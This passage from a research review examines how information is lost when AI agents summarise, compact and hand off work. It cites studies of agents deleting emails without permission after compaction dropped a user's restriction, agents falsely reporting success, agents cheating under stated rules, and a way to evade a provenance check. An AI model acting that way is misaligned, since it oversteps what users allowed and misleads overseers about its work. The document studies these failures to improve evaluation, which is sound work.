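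Most of KC and Budathoki's comparisons are with the files alone, so they measure the value of having any account at all. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the summary with the record. The summary achieved 79% of the record's reduction in events for Qwen, 57% for Gemma and 51% for Devstral. Its median first prompt was about 10,000 characters, against 87,000 for the record. For Qwen, the summary also led to fewer prompt tokens over the whole run than the record (602,000 against 811,000), although the agent took more steps.

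Neither kind of notes was always better. On one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while the summary and the full record both led to a solution. On another task, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they named the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the first agent's partial fix.

The main experiment had only one run per handoff point and view. When KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the points three times with Qwen, the reduction in events was similar, at 43–59%. They did not count the work of writing the notes. All three successors were fairly small open-weight models, and a stronger model might need less help from notes or make better use of them.

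### Why completion rates understate the loss

Task success can hide omissions in a report, because a successor can often rediscover what was left out. In KC and Budathoki's data, the missing information led mainly to extra work, which they call handoff debt. Quiz scores can hide errors and omissions too. In Spencer's quiz, the assistant correctly answered more than three quarters of the questions about facts that were distorted or absent in the notes.

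Limiting the successor's effort exposes more of the loss. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had another model compact its history to about 10% of its length, and let the agent continue with only as many actions as the successful run had left. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve compacting models. Among the failures, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary lacked something critical. The summary may not account for the whole drop, because even with its full history, the agent might sometimes need a few more actions than it did in the successful run.

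Files can also make up for a poor report. When Chen and colleagues stopped coding tasks a quarter of the way through, the agent finished 66.7% of them from the files, with no history or summary. With summaries, it finished an average of 64.0%. A reader who saw only the second figure might attribute that success to the summaries, though they contributed little to it.

KC and Budathoki's totals include an even easier case, the 61 of 181 handoff points where the first agent had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Successors given only the files succeeded at 77–95% of those points, but at 14–24% of the 110 points where work remained. A benchmark that combines the two kinds of points will overstate how well the handoffs work.

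Completion rates can also understate a report's fidelity when the receiving agent makes a mistake. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes handoff messages that correctly recorded an operation as complete, but the receiving agent repeated it. Evaluators can tell whether the information was missing or ignored by looking at the receiving agent's next action.

Hospitals have a similar problem. According to *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), reliable tools for measuring the quality of a handoff between shifts have been hard to find, so studies have typically counted the medical errors that follow. Even counting errors is difficult for the payments review, because a review that missed the double charge looks as finished as one that found it, and the error appears only after release, when customers complain.

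### Estimating how much information survives

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a summary by estimating the mutual information between the summary and its source, which requires neither a list of facts nor a task. The idea is that an informative summary should be much more probable given its own source than given other sources.

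The procedure starts with a set of N sources. A model writes a summary of each, and the tester calculates how probable that summary would have been given every source in the set. In the notation of the previous section, each report M with record H scores

log₂ [p(M|H) / average of p(M|H′) over all N records H′]

and the estimate is the average score. It can't exceed log₂N, however good the summaries are. When the summariser is answering a question about the source, He and colleagues calculate all the probabilities given that question.

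Suppose the retry report is 100 times as probable given the retry record as given any of the other four. Its average probability across the five records is then (1 + 4 × 0.01)/5, or 0.208, times its probability given the right record, and the score is log₂(1/0.208), or 2.27 bits. The maximum for five records is 2.32 bits. But a report of "some timeout edge cases" could score almost as highly, because no other subagent would be likely to write it. With so few records, the estimate shows little more than that the report is about retries. A larger set of similar records, such as a thousand retry reviews, would be a harder test.

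In He and colleagues' experiments, small models summarised long documents and larger models answered questions from the summaries. Accuracy was about 1.6 times as high with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 summariser as with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the summaries carried 5.5 times as many bits per token. On web pages, a model also predicted text better from summaries with more mutual information (a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text). But on financial filings, the estimate of mutual information was already near its maximum with 3-billion-parameter summarisers, so it no longer separated good summarisers from better ones.

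The estimate is useful for comparing summarisers across many documents with little effort, but it doesn't measure truth or importance. A model that reliably writes "no duplicate charges" after reading about duplicate charges would produce an informative but false report. He and colleagues found both false and incomplete summaries among their summarisers' errors. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of the errors, contained no answer in 33.3%, and left out necessary details in 30.4%.

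The method also needs the probability of every token in the summary, and the smallest models gave unreliable probabilities. He et al. mostly calculated them with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from another family, so the result partly reflects that model.

### Planting defects

A tester can track individual defects through the hierarchy, which none of these tests does. The tester plants known defects in a copy of the payments service, runs the whole review, and looks for each defect in the records, the subagents' reports and the final report.

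Suppose the tester plants ten defects, of which eight show up in the subagents' records, six in their reports and three in the final report. The subagents found 80% of the defects and reported 75% of those they found, and the orchestrator passed on 50% of those it received, so only 30% reached the release manager. Better reviewing by the subagents could have found at most two more defects, whereas faithful reports would have delivered five more. The tester also needs to run the system on unmodified copies, because a system that flags everything would pass on every planted defect.

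Zeng planted an error in a message rather than in the work. After three handoffs between small models, a program replaced the name of a task's owner with another plausible name. One copy of the chain continued with the wrong name and another with the right one, so any later difference came from the planted error. After three more handoffs, the wrong name remained in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message revealed the mistake, so an agent could have corrected it only by going back to the source.

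Tests with few planted defects give weak guarantees. Spencer planted 14 misleading claims in emails, and one of the memory designs never repeated any of them as fact. Spencer calculated that the design's true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. Planted defects may also be easier to find or describe than natural ones. A tester who plants only obvious defects will learn little about the kind that five subagents each see only faint signs of.

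### Re-grading claims of success

Many reports end with the claim that the task is done. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) checks this claim by rerunning the benchmark's own grading program on the saved output. A simple text search determines whether the agent's last message claims success. If it does and the new grading confirms a failure, the paper counts the claim as false.

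They applied this to five models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. On the 97 tasks they could regrade, they confirmed 17 false claims by Claude Opus 5, 27 by Gemini 3.6 Flash, 35 by Muse Spark 1.2, 40 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 29 of Sonnet's claims, they found no example of what they call a hard defect, such as a missing output. In such cases, the agent typically said that all checks had passed when its own numbers were already below the required level. On the Terminal-Bench benchmark, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol made clearly fewer false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol.

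Many recorded benchmark passes failed closer inspection. Sediqin and colleagues required that the grader confirm the pass, the answer come from traceable work, the agent make no serious false claim, and five repeated runs agree. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four conditions. The main reason for failure on Terminal-Bench was that repeated runs disagreed, so many of the rejected passes reflect unreliable agents more than misleading reports.

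Re-grading an agent's work checks whether its report is true, but not whether the report matches the record. An agent can honestly report success when all its own tests passed, even if its work fails a hidden test, so identifying misreporting requires both the record and the grade.

Sediqin and colleagues also tested their method for tracing answers by planting correct answers in runs that the method had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 planted answers that had no visible origin, but only 2 of the 45 that executed code had written. An agent could therefore get a made-up number past this check by having a script print it.

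### Models as judges

All of these methods except the mutual information estimate can use a model to judge whether a claim is supported or an answer is right. Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which confident language swayed model judges that were looking for false claims of success. None of the judges scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *MCAIR* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored 0.78–0.80 on the same scale when it judged agents from their final reports alone, while a detector that used the agents' internal activations scored 0.91–0.93.

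Those judges had little information or were much weaker than current models. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra with the full record and a list of common reporting errors, reached an average F1 score of 93%, about 13 points higher than the same model with only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. F1 combines precision and recall in finding the reports of each kind.

Strong judges can still disagree in ways that change a result. Spencer had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 grade the same 8,985 answers, and they agreed on 87.9%. Claude alone accepted 1,029 answers, and DeepSeek alone accepted 54. The growing graph overtook the fixed-size notes under both sets of grades. But after nine weeks, the best memory design scored higher than rereading the whole history under Claude's grades and lower under DeepSeek's. A recall of 60% can therefore mean different things depending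 on the judge, so comparisons should at least use the same judge throughout.

Zeng's design avoids much of this by having a program compare short answers with known facts. Sediqin and colleagues use fixed rules to reach their verdicts, and where a rule depends on a judgement, they take the majority of three model votes. In a sample of Claude Sonnet's false claims, the judge's severity ratings closely matched those of human annotators. Repeated voting reduces random errors, but votes from one model can all share the same bias.

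A judge's verdict is also easier to trust if a person can check it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) recommends that every automatic label include its evidence, a note on whether the test applied, and any human corrections. In the payments review, a judge that marks "no customer paid twice" as false should link to the three simulated timeouts in the log. The release manager can then check the verdict in a minute, without reading the other 37.

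## What is lost when an agent summarises its work once

When the retry subagent turns its record into a report, it selects what to mention, generalises from particular observations, rewords the result and cuts the text to length. A model does all this in one pass, so the four steps are mainly a way to classify what is lost.

Much of the evidence comes from compaction, which should be easier than reporting to an orchestrator because the writer and the reader are usually the same model with the same task.

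### Selecting

An agent about to continue a task needs the goal, the current state and the next step, so its summary may leave out failed attempts. For example, the retry subagent's record might contain "Tried the bank's test server. It never approves late, so I wrote a simulation", while its report reads "Simulated 40 timeouts". An engineer may then try to confirm the double charge on the test server, see nothing wrong in 100 attempts, and conclude that the subagent made a mistake.

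Standing instructions get lost in a similar way, because they apply throughout a task but are rarely the next thing to do. Suppose the release manager told the orchestrator, "Check whether the release is safe, but don't touch the live system until I say so." After compaction, the orchestrator's notes read "Goal: check whether the release is safe. Next: reproduce the double charge." The notes are accurate but omit the restriction, and the quickest way to act on them is to send a test payment through the live system. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that what a compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

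Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a very similar case. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to carry on. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 it deleted emails without permission afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction right after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

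For a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 such instructions, one at a time, into 50 long histories from each of three sources. The summarisers kept 17% of the instructions on average, but the share varied widely with the material and the prompt, from 6.7% to 98% for GPT-5.4 mini alone. They also took 126 constraints from GitHub issues (written reports of software problems) and had the summarisers condense the histories of the coding agents that had resolved those issues. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Most of the summarisers were small open-weight models, so frontier models may well do better.

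Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a smaller but still substantial loss in 44 real coding sessions. They used a model to extract 269 requirements that users had stated, and another to check for each one in the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge. The loss was very uneven:

| What the user had specified | Share dropped |
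|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues had frontier models rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not going online. On average, the first summary in a run omitted about one of the three rules, even though the model had been prompted to include constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules. It can reread its code to see what it has built, but no file lists the rules. However, the omissions didn't cause the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first summary.

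Wang and colleagues got much better results when the summariser no longer chose which instructions to keep. A small model read only the user's messages and kept a list of instructions, which software attached to the summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, a model complied with the instruction 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it.

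### Generalising

A report can save space by replacing several observations with a general statement. Suppose the performance subagent records "At 200 payments a second, with an empty database, no payment took over 2 seconds", but reports "The service is fast under load". The release manager can no longer see that nobody has tried a full database, or that 200 a second may be well below the holiday peak.

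In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for broad conclusions in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of a specified group, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. One trial had found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were on certain treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

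Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. Broad conclusions appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts and 89 of Llama 3.3's, but only 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rate in the summaries did not differ significantly from the rate in the originals for any Claude model. In a comparison using 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts.

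The measure is strict, since "the drug lowers blood sugar" may be a reasonable way to report a past result. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Still, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled when Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, which is a useful warning for anyone who writes prompts. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

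### Rewording

A report can cover the same facts as the agent's record but leave out the uncertainty. Suppose the database subagent's record contains "The new index may be why the nightly job is slow", and its report reads "The new index slows the nightly job". The release manager has an engineer remove the index, but the job is as slow as before.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, isolated this step by giving five models single sentences, which left little to select or cut. The models paraphrased findings from science and radiology, or rewrote them for newspaper readers and patients. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 30% of GPT-5.4 nano's rewrites and 49% of Llama 3.3's, and in up to 75% when models wrote for a newspaper. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered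 it. These rates are approximate, because people agree only weakly on which of two sentences sounds more certain.

Whole summaries have the same problem. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 labelled expressions of certainty or doubt, such as "possible pneumonia". The models wrote handoff summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Without an instruction to preserve hedges, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the expressions into definite statements. Adding the instruction did not fully prevent this. Software had labelled the expressions, and a manual check of a sample found 82% of the labels correct, so some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors.

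Summaries may be especially likely to drop informal doubts. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges, while formal hedges became slightly more frequent. Many of an agent's doubts are probably conversational, such as "hmm, not sure the simulation gets this right" in the middle of a long stretch of reasoning.

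The two studies of older and newer models disagree about whether lowering a model's temperature helps. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next token, which is equivalent to temperature 0, increased changes in certainty, mostly towards greater certainty. A developer who lowers the temperature to keep conclusions narrow might therefore get more confident ones.

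### Cutting to length

A length limit can force an agent to cut material that is true, relevant and well worded. Suppose the retry subagent drafts "Turning off automatic retries prevents the double charge, except for subscriptions", then drops the last three words to fit. The shortened sentence still reads well. The release manager ships with retries turned off, and the system still charges subscribers twice.

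Wang and colleagues varied the length of the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, even though they had up to ten times as much material to cover. On histories of agents using tools, retention of instructions reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, whereas at 100,000 tokens gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two prompts. Instructions near the end of a history generally survived better than those at the start, so distance from the request for a summary may contribute to the decline, along with lack of space.

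Some models' summaries also lose more than others' under the same length limit. When Chen and colleagues had twelve models compact a history to about 10% of its length, the agent finished 68.5% of the tasks with the best model's summaries and 46.0% with the worst's.

### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The doubts stay with the person who saw the evidence, and the next reader can do little except decide how far to trust the sender. No large organisation could work without this, since nobody at the top could read all the evidence. But it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the summaries, because everyone above them reasons from their conclusions.

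An agent that summarises its work once can easily leave out the source of a claim. Suppose the retry subagent's record contains "A code comment from 2021 gives the bank's time limit as 10 seconds", and its report reads "The bank answers within 10 seconds". That may be true, but suppose the performance subagent has read the bank's current documentation and reports 15 seconds. The orchestrator now has two numbers and no basis for choosing between them. If the reports had included their sources, it could easily have chosen the figure from the current documentation.

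Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the same problem between AI agents. An agent often has to hand over a single answer, search query or tool call, however unsure it is. An agent that favours one explanation by 51% to 49% can send the same text as an agent with no doubts. A complete, well-formatted message may also look as if someone has checked it. For every model tested, receiving agents were less overconfident when they also got a signal of the sender's uncertainty.

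Adding a confidence score to a summary gives the reader only part of what it needs. *LProp* (2026) points out that a score alone doesn't convey the alternatives an agent would need to revise a decision later. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a value can be passed between agents but lose its link to what it qualifies. For example, "Double charge, confidence 70%" could mean that the defect probably exists, or that real banks probably approve late often enough for it to matter. "Seen in 3 of 40 simulated timeouts; frequency with real banks unknown" is only a little longer and gives the orchestrator evidence it can judge.

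### Losses in the brief

An orchestrator also summarises when it writes a brief, and anything it leaves out can spoil the report it gets back. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had seven models build AI agents for businesses. In one setup, an orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and delegated the coding to a subagent that saw only the orchestrator's brief. For some tasks, the finished agent would receive documents in a field called "file_data", so the code had to use that exact name.

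In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name but left it out of every brief. Twenty-four of these were among the 42 builds of an agent that checks documents for policy violations. In one of those 24, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned attached files in its brief and wrote that the document text would be somewhere in the input. The subagent wrote code that looked for "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never read the contract it was supposed to check. A subagent in this position can truthfully report that it has done everything in its brief.

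Policy-checking builds with this loss scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest. Part of that gap is probably due to the models themselves, because weaker ones lost the name more often, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it. Delegation still seems to have contributed. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that wrote the code could read the specification itself, they never failed to read the attachments. Srivastava and colleagues could count this loss only because it involved an exact name. They expect orchestrators also fail to pass on domain rules and customers' answers, but those losses are much harder to count.

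*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well models write briefs. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six subagents and 7 to 13 pieces of information, and the model has to give each subagent exactly the pieces it needs. In half of the tests the model only assigns the pieces, and in the other half it writes the briefs. On average, the 33 models tested got everything right in 17.2% of tests. GPT-5.5 did best, at 62.0%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 31.4%. A single missing or unneeded piece counts as failure, so many of the failed briefs were probably usable, but Sun and colleagues didn't run the subagents to check.

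Models often overlooked background that several subagents needed. Depending on how the scenario organised the work, they failed to assign it to 12–39% of the subagents that did the work and to 17–45% of those that reviewed it. The payments subagents are all reviewers, and several of them need to know that this bank sometimes approves late.

Models also passed on too much. When they only had to assign the pieces, they gave about 2.2 per scenario to subagents that didn't need them, while GPT-5.5 gave out about 0.5. Some of these leaks could do harm. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a coding subagent receives the private tests meant for its reviewer and can then write code that passes them without solving the problem.

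### What the writer cannot know

Even a careful subagent has to guess what its reader will need, because that often depends on things the subagent hasn't seen. Suppose the retry subagent notices that every retry opens a new database connection. This has nothing to do with double charges, so the subagent leaves it out of its report. The performance subagent reports that the service sometimes runs out of connections and that it can't tell why. The orchestrator needs the omitted detail to explain the shortage, but the retry subagent couldn't have known that.

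As a precaution, an agent can keep the full record and tell the reader where it is. Salle and colleagues tested this with compaction. They saved the whole history to a file and named the file in the summary. This didn't clearly improve any model's score, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The tasks may have been a poor test, because the agents could recover most of what they needed from their own working files.

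Stating the purpose of a task makes it easier for the subagent to guess which findings matter. "Review the retry code" gives it little basis for ranking a double charge above an inconsistent variable name. "We decide on Friday whether to ship, so report anything that could make a customer pay the wrong amount" lets it check whether each finding could change that decision. By that test, the summary clearly has to include the exception for subscriptions.

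There is little direct evidence on how much stating a purpose helps. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, agents got more answers right when the reader first asked for what it needed, which is close to stating a purpose. Most of the other evidence concerns prompts that ask for a type of content. When Wang and colleagues asked summarisers specifically for the user's instructions, retention rose, but it stayed below 40% on ordinary chat histories. This was still a better result than Peters and Chin-Yee got with a general request for accuracy.

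Writing a report for one purpose can also make it less useful for others. A subagent that reports only what could make a customer pay the wrong amount has even less reason to mention the database connections.

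## How losses build up when summaries are summarised

If the retry subagent starts subagents of its own, each of their findings passes through three reports before reaching the release manager. If each report keeps a fraction f of the facts its writer receives, n reports in a row keep fⁿ of them. With f at 80%, three reports keep 51% of the facts and six keep 26%. With f at 50%, six reports keep 1.6%. For half of the facts to remain after six reports, each report would have to keep 89%.

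Economists used this kind of arithmetic in the 1960s to explain why large organisations are hard to run. Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) applied it to government offices. Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) argued that such losses limit how large a firm can profitably grow. Downs called the loss as orders move down "authority leakage", and Econlib calls the corresponding loss on the way up "information leakage". Anchan and Sen also assume a fixed f, because their handoff tax is the same at every handoff.

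### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every fact has the same chance of surviving each report, but some facts are much more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of the facts always survive and the other half are fragile, with a 60% chance each time. A tester who measured only the first report would see 80% of the facts survive and predict 26% after six reports. The actual figure would be 52%, made up of the half that always survive and about one in twenty of the fragile facts. If the double charge is one of the fragile facts, its chance of reaching the top is about 5%, so the formula underestimates the average survival rate but greatly overestimates the chance that this important fact survives.

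Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations down chains of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and asked each agent to share the important parts with the next. They tracked 26 facts from the article. The chains lost about two thirds of these facts in the first 20 handoffs and almost none after that. An average of 8.8 facts remained at the end. If the early rate of loss had continued, only about 0.1 would have remained.

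Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the name of the city survived in every chain of agents, but half of the hedges and claims, such as a councilman's argument that the timeline was unrealistic, were gone after one handoff. When they asked one more agent to rewrite the final text for a human reader, it recovered almost none of what had been lost.

The surviving facts were probably so stable because the same model, given the same instruction, made the same choice each time. Shared habits do more harm when they affect agents working side by side. Suppose all five payments subagents notice the same fault, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. If their choices are independent, at least one reports it 97% of the time. If they always make the same choice, the orchestrator learns of the fault only 50% of the time, no more often than it would with one subagent. For subagents that run on one model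 with similar prompts, the probability will be somewhere in between.

The value of f also depends on the instructions and the model. Zeng told agents to pass on everything instead of just the important parts. After six handoffs, chains running on DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. When the instruction was to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, they kept all the facts. Chains running on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model kept only 61–82%.

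Even the small model's losses did not follow a constant f. When it had to put the facts into fixed JSON fields, it lost 20% of them in the first conversion but less than 5 percentage points over the next five handoffs. With free prose, it lost about 22 points over the same five handoffs.

Zeng concludes that severe losses come from weak models or from tasks in which each agent transforms the content. Each agent transformed the content in Ao and colleagues' relays, where accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. A subagent that reports on 150,000 tokens in 1,000 must also transform the content, because it can't copy it all.

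### Eight agents, one life each

Zeng's facts were complete before the first agent read them, but an agent partway through a job also has to pass on things it has only half worked out, often in a summary based on an earlier summary. *Context Compaction Theory* explains that deployed agents build each compaction on the last because going back to the full history every time would take a lot of compute. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) cites a field report of 59 compactions in 26 days. Its own tests found that a single compaction did little harm to an agent's ability to continue, although agents did reread some material.

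In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured what is lost over a series of such summaries. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. An agent that takes more than a few moves to get this right loses its "life".

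The agent starts with none of this information, not even the goal. It scores from 0 to 5 marks in each life, depending on how far it gets. The layout and starting values change between lives but the rules don't, so an agent can reuse a rule but can't repeat the moves that worked last time.

Each world has a designer's note that explains its rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and in 0.6% without it, so an agent that fails in these worlds lacks knowledge that would fit in a very short note.

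Liu's main comparison was between a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history, and a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain read a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor, played, and wrote a new note for its successor based on the old note and its own life.

| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Designer's note | Share of learning lost | Lives the chain was worth |
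|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

*Average marks in Liu's experiment. The scores for the chain and the single agent are for lives 5 to 8. The results for DeepSeek cover 31 worlds.*

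In the table, GPT-6.1 Sol's single agent scored 2.45 marks more than an agent with no information, while its chain scored only 1.81 more. The chain therefore lost 0.64 marks, or 26% of the single agent's gain, in passing on notes. By its eighth life, the chain was doing about as well as the single agent had in its fourth. Across all six models, the chains lost between 19% and 48% of the single agent's gain, and their final scores matched those of a single agent after 2.5 to 4.1 lives.

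Chains lost more in worlds that took longer to work out. Sol's chains lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in the 13 worlds that its single agent solved within two lives. They lost 0.62 marks in the 20 worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that the single agent never solved. Weaker models lost most in worlds that the strongest model solved easily. A better model will therefore pass on easy discoveries with little loss, but it may lose just as much of the discoveries at the limit of its ability.

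### Writing from the last note or from the record

A handoff in this chain changes three things at once. A new agent takes over, it gets a 300-character note instead of the full history, and the agent that wrote the note had seen only an earlier note and one life. Liu separated the three changes with two more chains. In one, each agent read the full record of all earlier lives and no note. In the other, each agent played from a 300-character note but could read the full record of all earlier lives when writing the next note.

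Write M for the single agent's score, F for the chain with full records, C for the chain whose notes came from full records, and R for the ordinary chain. The loss then splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part is the loss from changing the agent, the second is the loss from compressing once, and the third is the loss from compressing repeatedly. Liu measured all three parts for three models, using the ten worlds where each model had lost the most.

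| Marks lost to | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Share due to repeated compression | 82% | 70% | 40% |

*How Liu's three parts add up on each model's ten worst worlds.*

Replacing the agent caused little or no loss, and fresh agents running on Astra did slightly better than the one that had been running from the start. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing new notes based on earlier notes. Terra lost about as much from a single compression, so giving it the full record helped less.

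Choosing the worlds with the largest losses probably exaggerates the benefit, because in some of them the ordinary chain will have just been unlucky. Across all 56 worlds, notes written from the record recovered 0.39 of Sol's 0.64 lost marks, or about 61%. On the 29 worlds that Liu ran for Astra, they recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 lost marks.

Changing the instructions affected scores much less than giving agents access to the record. On its ten worst worlds, Sol's ordinary chain scored 1.65 marks. It scored 1.98 when Liu asked each agent to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when agents had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. When agents wrote their notes from the record, with the original request and the same 300 characters, the chain scored 3.47.

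Longer notes also helped, which somewhat weakens the case for always going back to the record. With 1,500 characters, Sol's ordinary chain scored 3.83, while notes written from the record stayed at 3.47. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions, so a later agent can still put them together. Most subagents' reports are longer than 1,500 characters, but they also have far more to cover than notes on one of these small worlds.

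Across all the worlds, the share of facts that Sol's notes stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% after the fifth, then levelled off. From one note to the next, 89% of the correct facts survived and 14% of the missing ones appeared. At those rates, gains and losses would balance at about 56%, close to where the share levelled off. Wrong facts were rare, but successors repeated 60% of them and corrected only 16%.

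A payments review could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the retry review takes three sessions, each run by a new subagent that starts from the previous one's note. The first subagent sees a customer pay twice at 2:10 a.m. in the simulation, can't reproduce it, and writes "One duplicate charge, cause unknown." The second sees nothing unusual and shortens the note to "Duplicates are rare." The third sees a duplicate at 2:40 a.m. Both duplicates occurred during the bank's nightly maintenance, but the third subagent can't tell, because the first had no reason to mention the time. If the third subagent could read the first session's log, it would see both times.

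Liu doesn't claim that losses this large would occur in real work, where the rules are messier and nobody can list them all. Liu's agents also work one after another, each with new experience to add, while an orchestrator merges several reports at once and may have no experience of its own. Wu and colleagues' book summaries did form a tree, and errors accumulated there too, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the first compression from the effects of later ones. Going back to the record would also take far more work in the payments review than in Liu's worlds, where a life lasts at most 60 moves.

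### Chains of people

Experiments on repeated retelling are much older than language models. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which each person read a story and wrote it down from memory for the next person to read. His best-known example was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that was strange to his English participants. The retellings became shorter and more conventional, and unfamiliar details disappeared or turned into familiar ones. For example, canoes became boats.

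Donald Campbell's *Systematic Error on the Part of Human Links in Communication Systems* (1958) lists errors that people tend to make when they relay messages. They shorten a message, lose its middle, and make it more like earlier messages or the one they expected. Because most people share these tendencies, the message shifts in the same direction with each retelling, whereas some random errors would cancel out.

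Chains of people can also do very well. Liu modelled the relay on an experiment in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), in which ten chains of eight people played ten unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives per game, then left a message for the next player and received a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did. Players in the first generation completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. In most games, the chains got as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly as many lives.

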